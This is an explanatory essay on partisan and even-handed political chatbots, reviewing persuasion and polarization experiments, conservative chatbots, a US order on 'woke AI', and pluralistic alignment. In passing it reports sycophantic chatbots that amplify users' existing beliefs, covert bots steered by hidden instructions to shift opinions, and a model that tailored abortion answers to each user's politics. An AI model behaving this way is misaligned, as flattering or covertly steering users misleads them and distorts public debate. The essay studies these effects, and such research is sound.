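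People in this experiment moved about 6 percentage points less when the model argued against their own party. That differs from Fisher and colleagues' results, perhaps because partisans know their party's position on immigration but not on the Lacey Act. If the result replicates, chatbots that share a user's politics would push the parties apart more than opposing chatbots could bring them together. But Aldahoul and colleagues had predicted no difference, their pilot study had suggested the opposite effect, and the result remained significant after statistical correction only when they pooled natural and instructed chats. They want it replicated before anyone relies on it.

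### Feelings about the other party

Rozado might have meant polarization in people's feelings toward the parties as well as in their opinions on policy. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) studied these feelings, called affective polarization, in 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant wrote down a position on an issue of their choice. A GPT-4.1 chatbot then spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the position, for up to four exchanges. Participants rated their warmth toward each party from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Affective polarization is the rating for their own party minus the rating for the other, and it averaged 47.5 at the start.

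In Kim and colleagues' study, the baseline group talked to an agreeing bot from their own party, which is roughly what someone who has moved to a friendly partisan chatbot does. Compared with that group, affective polarization was 5.29 points lower among people who talked to an agreeing bot from the other party and 3.12 points lower among those who talked to a disagreeing bot from their own party. The agreeing bot from the other party mostly made people warmer toward that party, while the disagreeing bot made them cooler toward their own, which not everyone would consider an improvement.

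The result for a disagreeing bot from the other party was also 3.02 points below the baseline. This result is less certain, because it was no longer significant when the team looked only at people who had correctly noticed whether their bot agreed with them. The chatbots were so polite that only 54% of people who talked to a disagreeing bot from their own party realized it mostly disagreed with them.

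In a supplementary analysis of the before-and-after ratings, affective polarization rose by 1.76 points in the agreeing-ally group (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 3.02), rather than merely failing to fall. By the same estimates, it fell by about 3.0 points with the agreeing opponent and about 1.0 with the disagreeing ally. So nearly two-thirds of the disagreeing ally's apparent benefit came from the rise in the agreeing-ally group. But every participant talked to a political bot, so part of that rise could have come from spending several minutes thinking about politics rather than from the bot's agreement.

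This is the closest thing to a direct test of the last link in Rozado's chain. It gives him some support on feelings but none on policy, since participants' own positions didn't measurably change in any group. The rise in animosity was small, and when 1,627 participants answered again at least a month later, the groups no longer differed in affective polarization. One of the few lasting differences was that people who had met a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as further from their personal view.

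Participants liked the agreeing ally best. They rated their satisfaction with the other three bots 0.28 to 0.80 points lower on a five-point scale, and were less willing to have another such conversation. If users choose what they enjoy, they will tend to choose the only bot in this experiment that made participants slightly more hostile to the other party.

### Practicing on a simulated opponent

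Talking to the other side's bot looks more promising when people use it to learn what their opponents think. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 500 Democrats and Republicans talk about environmental policy for ten minutes with a GPT-4o bot that answered as a typical member of the other party. Participants were told to find out what the other side thought. Afterwards, their warmth toward that party was 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale.

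That study had no control group, so the act of chatting, or answering the question twice, could have produced the change. In a follow-up with 679 Democrats, one control group had a conversation about whether cats or dogs are better, and another played the arcade game Space Invaders. Democrats who had talked to the Republican bot rated Republicans at 29.2, compared with about 17 in both control groups, so the bot did make Democrats warmer toward Republicans. Republicans took the warmth test only in the study without controls, where their gain was smaller.

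The effect doesn't last long, though. In another experiment with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute chat raised warmth by 9.75 points over the cats-and-dogs control. A week later, the difference was 1.03 points and no longer statistically significant. Other analyses of the data do find a small remaining effect, concentrated among the most extreme partisans.

The bots exaggerated the views of both parties. On the same six questions about green consumption, the Republican bot averaged 3.08 out of 5, while actual Republicans averaged 3.73, and the Democratic bot scored higher than actual Democrats. The Republican bot still helped because Democrats' own guesses about Republicans were even further off. This matters for RightWingGPT because Rozado designed its politics as a mirror image of ChatGPT's, not as a sample of conservative opinion. A somewhat exaggerated conservative bot can still give a liberal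 a more accurate picture of conservatives if the liberal's original picture was more exaggerated than the bot. A user who started with a fairly accurate picture of the other side could end up with a less accurate one.

People would also have to want the conversation. In a further experiment, Lira Luttges and colleagues let partisans avoid a three-minute political chat by spending time reflecting on their own death. They would accept 9.65 minutes of this to avoid a human opponent but only 5.06 minutes to avoid a bot. Partisans were much less averse to talking to a bot, but they would still reflect on death for longer than the chat would have lasted, so few people are likely to seek out the other side's chatbot for fun.

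### Bots that always agree

A sycophantic chatbot can reinforce a user's views without having a partisan leaning of its own. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three GPT-3.5 bots on whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One always opposed the participant, one always agreed, and one gave an argument for each side. Among the 83 student participants, 59% changed their stance after talking to the opposing bot, 33% after the agreeing one and 31% after the balanced one.

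The opposing bot's lead over the balanced bot was statistically significant. The paper is inconsistent about the opposing bot's lead over the agreeing bot, which a summary table lists as significant but the main text does not. The counts, 16 of 27 people for the opposing bot and 9 of 27 for the agreeing bot, support the main text, because the same kind of chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

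This measure also can't detect the effect that Rozado feared. Song and colleagues recorded only whether people supported the claim, opposed it or took no clear stance, so someone who went from mild to fierce agreement counted as unchanged. Participants next discussed the topic with a person who followed a script for disagreeing with them. Those who had talked to the agreeing bot expressed agreement in 49% of exchanges, compared with 31% for those who had talked to the opposing bot. This result fits poorly with a simple echo-chamber explanation, and a bot that agrees with everything may have modeled agreeable manners as well as opinions. The opposing bot changed the most minds, but participants trusted it least, so it would probably lose its users first.

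Other researchers have directly measured how extreme people's attitudes become. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month field experiment, summarizes work by Rathje and colleagues (2025) and Cheng and colleagues (2026) on chatbots that validate their users. People often prefer these chatbots, even though they can make attitudes more extreme, increase confidence and dependence, or weaken the intention to act kindly toward others. The proposal also considers the possibility that talking with an AI encourages deliberation and makes people more moderate. It argues that nobody has adequately tested either mechanism over months of real use.

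If sycophancy does make views more extreme, a liberal and a conservative could drift apart while using the same chatbot.

### Partisan models as propaganda

Someone who opens a chatbot called RightWingGPT knows roughly what to expect. A covert partisan model is presented as a neutral product or a human account, so its users don't know they are choosing a partisan source. Most of the persuasion experiments above are closer to the covert case, because participants didn't know about the bot's instructions. They are weaker evidence of how an openly conservative or liberal chatbot would affect people's views.

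It isn't clear that a warning would help much. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people who talked to a biased bot later said it was biased, and their views had shifted about as much as those of people who hadn't noticed. But the sample was small, and people judged the bias only after the chat, so the experiment can't show what a label at the start would do. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes a separate test that found little evidence that AI persuades because people see it as an objective source, which suggests that the arguments are mostly what persuades people.

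Labeling a chatbot as partisan may change how people respond to it more than labeling it as AI. The study of fact-checking on X found that Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok. An openly partisan chatbot might therefore put off its opponents but still influence its supporters, which would make it the bigger worry for polarization. A covert one could influence both groups, so it would be the bigger worry for elections.

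The effects are large compared with those of political campaigning, which are usually small. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI-written opposing arguments moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and Lira Luttges and colleagues cite research in which brief AI conversations shifted candidate preferences in real elections. Aldahoul and colleagues found an average effect of 3.5 points across instructed and natural chats. They compare this with estimates that campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race and by 2.3 points in lesser-known races in 2018. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because changing someone's mind about a policy is not the same as changing their vote.

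A partisan chatbot that persuades people is easy to build. Fisher and colleagues needed only a hidden instruction to make one. Aldahoul and colleagues expect that governments, companies or wealthy individuals could fund a cheap, popular model as a political investment, much as rich people have long bought newspapers. Users might choose it for its price and never learn about its politics.

It is much less certain whether this would work outside an experiment. The best precedent is Fox News. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate by DellaVigna and Kaplan that the channel's arrival in 1996 persuaded between 3% and 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. That estimate comes from real elections and a channel that people chose to watch day after day. The chatbot experiments isolate cause and effect better, but most last a few minutes, measure opinions immediately afterwards and use participants recruited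 to talk to the bot.

An influence campaign has to find its own audience, and getting people to talk to a chatbot may be harder than persuading them. Aldahoul and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, but in 391 of the chats the participant typed nothing before the three minutes ran out.

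## Would many partisan chatbots serve pluralism better than one even-handed one?

If a country has a conservative, a liberal and a socialist chatbot, people can choose among three political outlooks, but someone who uses only one chatbot gets only one outlook. A single chatbot can explain all three to every user, but its maker decides which outlooks to include. Much of the argument over partisan chatbots depends on which of these problems worries people more.

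### Conservative chatbots as a corrective

In 2023, TUSK, the maker of a web browser marketed as free from censorship, released a conservative chatbot called GIPPR, after Ronald Reagan's nickname. It runs on OpenAI's technology. Fox Business' *New conservative AI chatbot drops, named after President Reagan* reports that TUSK's founder, Jeff Bermant, found ChatGPT's answers unacceptable when he asked whether elementary schools should teach children about transgender identity and fluid sexuality. He believes "cancel culture" now extends to AI and that conservatives need a chatbot that won't shame them for their beliefs. He also calls GIPPR truthful and center-right, and says his team is open to building a chatbot with no bias.

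Bermant complains both that ChatGPT is biased and that conservatives have no chatbot that shares their outlook. The first complaint calls for a less biased chatbot, and the second for a conservative one. GIPPR's statement to Fox Business that Joe Biden was a figurehead for the progressive left only makes sense as an answer to the second complaint.

The Brookings Institution's *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization in July 2025. Elon Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The version he released the next day named low birth rates instead. The question is a matter of opinion, so Musk's fix replaced one opinion with another rather than correcting a factual error.

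A chatbot's conservative branding is a poor guide to the answers users will get. Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search come from conservative social media companies that, according to Brookings, want to counter the liberal bias of mainstream chatbots. Brookings researchers gave both chatbots two political quizzes, using the forced-choice wording from Rozado's 2024 study. Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots they tested, and it rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. But when asked each question three times, it changed its answer on 42.5% of them. Truth Search cited only a handful of conservative-leaning outlets but still scored on the left in both quizzes, probably because it runs on Perplexity's general-purpose search engine.

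Brookings objects that training conservative alternatives will further polarize an information system that people already use in separate silos. Several participants at a March 2025 conference of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, accepted the risk of echo chambers because they thought it would be worse for a few companies to impose their political beliefs on everyone. They expected companies to offer users a menu of models with different, openly measured slants. This reply is strongest while the popular models all lean the same way, since a conservative model then adds a missing perspective. It also depends on honest labels, and Truth Search suggests that someone other than a model's maker would have to measure its slant.

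### The American order on "woke AI"

Some conservative critics want neutrality instead of a rival bias. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, requires federal agencies to buy only truthful language models that work as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Michigan Public (2025) quotes Trump as saying the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that David Sacks, who helped design the order, described the requirement as a standard of truthfulness.

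On this wording, a covert RightWingGPT would break the rule, and so would a covert LeftWingGPT. An openly conservative model might pass, because vendors can meet the order's neutrality requirement partly by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

The order's examples of ideology, though, include diversity programs, critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism but nothing conservative. Brookings sees this as pressure toward conservative beliefs disguised as neutrality. The rule is broader than its examples, so its fairness depends on whether agencies would also reject a model with a hidden conservative slant.

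The order covers only what the federal government buys, and it says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace. At the Hoover Institution conference four months earlier, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh had said that a law requiring neutral AI models would probably violate the First Amendment.

### One model that both sides approve of

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want even-handed models, and both have published ways of measuring political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that scores models' answers for five kinds of bias, using about 500 prompts with different political slants on 100 topics. OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. When biased, the models mostly stated personal opinions, covered the sides unevenly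 or escalated the user's charged language. Anthropic published its measure for Claude in 2025. Outsiders can't fully check either measure, and Brookings complains that it is unclear how the companies developed them and whether anyone has audited them.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a definition that outsiders can test. For a contested question, they ask people on each side how much they approve of an answer. A neutral answer has to meet two conditions. No other answer may raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, and among the answers that pass this test, the neutral one has the smallest gap between the sides:

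y* = the answer in P that minimizes |s₁ − s₂|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval scores, and P is the set of answers that pass the first test (the Pareto frontier).

To test this, Stray and colleagues took 200 questions on 20 American issues from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated. Five models answered each question as they would by default. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. The 7,434 participants rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. Scores run from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

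| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answers show why the definition needs both conditions. The two sides liked them almost equally, but both liked the balanced answers more. The balanced answer came out as the most neutral on 60% of the issues.

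Rozado expects conservatives who dislike ChatGPT's default answers to leave it. Switching from GPT's default answer to its balanced one raised approval by 0.08 on the conservative side and lowered it by only 0.03 on the liberal side. A fully conservative answer would have raised conservative approval by another 0.06. So a better-balanced mainstream chatbot could provide more than half of what a conservative would gain from a partisan one.

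The balanced answer did worse than average on some issues. Conservatives rated it 26% lower than an answer from their own side on abortion, and liberals rated it 14% lower on defunding the police. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the question didn't have two sides. The score of 0.68 is also lukewarm, between neutral and mild approval. Participants rated answers to other people's questions and never had to choose a chatbot, so we can't tell from the study how many of them would stay with a balanced one.

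Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, make the more basic objection that a moderate answer is also a political position. Declining to answer favors whichever side is already stronger, and even the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance. Neutrality is also technically difficult because models learn from biased text and biased human ratings.

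Fisher and colleagues argue, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so developers needn't give up on it. They describe eight ways to approximate it, such as having a model refuse a question, present every reasonable view, or label its own answer as biased. Each has a drawback. Refusal is fair to both sides but leaves the user without help. Presenting every view can overload the reader or make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one. When they tested several models on political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented a range of views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. Small differences between models mean little, however, because GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and matched human judgments only 75% of the time.

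The impossibility argument rules out perfect neutrality, but it isn't a reason to prefer partisan chatbots. An answer that scores 0.68 and 0.69 is much closer to neutral than one that scores 0.74 and 0.48. A more practical limit is that Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values. On a factual question such as the cause of climate change, a correct answer may be unpopular with one side, and a developer who aimed for equal approval could make the model less accurate.

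### One model that each user adjusts

In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), an early answer to complaints about bias, OpenAI said that each user should be able to customize an AI "up to limits defined by society". This would mean allowing answers that other people, including OpenAI's own staff, might strongly disagree with. OpenAI warned that extreme customization could produce sycophantic AIs that "mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". It wanted the public to help set the defaults and the outer limits, and said that building a single, monolithic system would break its commitment to avoid concentrating power.

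The current rules are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Users still have a lot of control, but OpenAI now sets what were called "limits defined by society."

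OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* makes objectivity ChatGPT's default, especially on contested political and cultural questions, where OpenAI wants it to present several perspectives instead of a single answer. In the February 2025 Model Spec, this was a rule called "Assume an objective point of view". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, lists it among the user-level rules. His later review, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), finds the October version similar in philosophy and practice, and notes that users can still explicitly override user-level rules. If objectivity is still one of them, a conservative who wants conservative answers can ask ChatGPT for them and doesn't need a separate RightWingGPT.

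The danger is that the model adjusts to a user's politics without being asked. Fisher and colleagues call mirroring each user's politics "reflective neutrality", because the model's maker doesn't impose one bias on everyone, but they warn that it may reinforce users' existing biases. OpenAI's October update added guidance on using conversations and memories to work out what a person wants, and these can also reveal the person's politics.

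OpenAI's defenders can reply that answering an explicit request differs from guessing what the user wants to hear. Someone who asks for a conservative answer knows that it is conservative, and can ask for the liberal one next. The new Spec also criticizes models that optimize for immediate approval, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. The distinction is sound in principle, but GPT-5.5 didn't keep to it in Timoneda's audit, where it gave liberals and conservatives different answers on abortion after hearing their opinions.

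### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways an AI model could serve people with different values. They lead to very different answers to a question such as "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" Suppose 60% of a country's adults want to raise it, 30% want to keep it as it is and 10% want to abolish it.

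A model with Overton pluralism presents all the reasonable answers at once. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population agrees with it. The model would give the case for raising the minimum wage, keeping it and abolishing it, perhaps with the level of support for each. If asked for the current minimum wage, it would give only the correct figure. It is hard to decide whether a view held by 10% of people belongs in the window, because including it could create false balance and leaving it out could exclude a legitimate view.

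Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully adopts a chosen perspective. It might argue as a free-market conservative that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, or as a trade unionist that low-paid workers need more bargaining power. Giving a different answer for each perspective isn't enough. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a model can respond to a label without representing the people behind it. Broad labels also encourage stereotypes, since conservatives don't all agree about wages.

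With distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer about as often as the population does. Asked the question a thousand times, it would answer in favor of raising the minimum wage about 600 times, leaving it alone about 300 times and abolishing it about 100 times. This is useful for simulating a survey but odd for advising a person, who would see only one view, picked by chance. Sorensen and colleagues also found that companies' later training usually moves models away from this goal. For Google's Gemma, the distance between its answers and those of Americans in an international survey rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match.

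A single model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions. RightWingGPT alone satisfies none of them. It is like a steerable model fixed on one viewpoint, and it may not represent even that viewpoint faithfully, because Rozado defined it as ChatGPT's mirror image. RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT together would give users a crude form of steering, a choice between two viewpoints.

Separate models can also work as parts of a larger system. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such design, Modular Pluralism, in which a general model consults several models that each represent a particular community, and another model merges their answers into one. Users get a range of views without having to consult each model themselves. The same paper reports training one small model to produce that range directly. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*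 (2026) describes Group Preference Optimization, which adapts one model to a group from a few examples and so reduces the cost of keeping a separate model for every population.

None of these researchers' proposals requires unlimited personalization. Sorensen and colleagues want models that people can steer toward many perspectives "within an acceptable range", and suggest ruling out some, such as hate speech. They leave others to decide what that range should be, which is the same problem OpenAI faced in 2023.

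### The case for three answers at once

DepolarizingGPT's website comes closest to Overton pluralism, because every visitor sees the left, right and "integrating" answers together. The integrating answer was shaped by the ideas of the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank cofounded by the political philosopher McIntosh. In *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization*, Rozado and McIntosh argue that every AI has a bias and that showing several biases openly is better than denying having one. They hope that seeing responsible versions of both sides will make people less likely to vilify their opponents. Rozado told Fox News that people could then "expand beyond their own views and make up their own minds".

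On the minimum wage, a visitor would get an argument from each side and then a proposal meant to combine their values. Rozado and McIntosh say this third answer aims for a "higher ground" beyond left and right and avoids splitting the difference. Its method comes from the institute's own policy platform, which tries to integrate progressive, modernist and traditional worldviews. The third answer is the weak point because it rests on a political doctrine that a reader could reasonably reject, yet the site presents it as resolving the other two. The label can mislead even informed readers. The Hoover Institution, for example, described the model as built to give centrist answers, which its makers say they were trying to get past.

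Its makers have a partial defense. They disclose where the third answer comes from and admit that some integrating answers fall short. Visitors who distrust that answer can still read the other two. The balanced answers that Stray and colleagues tested avoid the problem more simply, by ending with the disagreement instead of a solution. A site could also keep the integrating answer and label it with the institute's name.

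Two opposing answers don't cover the whole range of political views either. A libertarian and a religious conservative may disagree about the minimum wage, and a single right-wing answer can only represent one of them or blur the difference. The makers also left out views they considered extreme, so their own judgment limited the range.

### Variety on the market and variety on the screen

Fisher and colleagues list a market of differently biased chatbots as one of their eight approximations of neutrality, and call it "neutrality through diversity". In their formal version, the market qualifies if the variance of the available models' answers exceeds some threshold. This condition doesn't depend on who uses which model, so a country whose only chatbots were LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT could easily meet it even if no one used both.

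The authors hope people will compare systems, and they say the idea only works if users know each system's bias. But most liberals and conservatives in He and colleagues' experiment chose the bot with sources friendlier to their own side, even though the menu listed the outlets. A more varied market would give people like them more choice but little more exposure to opposing views. An even-handed model exposes them to those views by default, so it is the better form of pluralism for the individual reader.

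An omission is more dangerous in a single even-handed chatbot than in one of many partisan ones. If a partisan chatbot leaves out a good argument, its rivals may still include it, but if everybody uses the same chatbot, many people may never hear the argument and would have no obvious reason to suspect a gap. Competition between chatbot makers protects against such omissions in a way that a better definition of balance can't.

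The two kinds of variety are compatible. Stray and colleagues would rather antagonistic groups share a trusted source than each trust a rival one, but they don't want every AI to be neutral, and they see good arguments for some that advocate a cause. They want several widely used models that both sides trust. If companies built such models independently, a reader could see the main arguments on the minimum wage without changing chatbots, and could still consult a RightWingGPT to hear one side argued forcefully.
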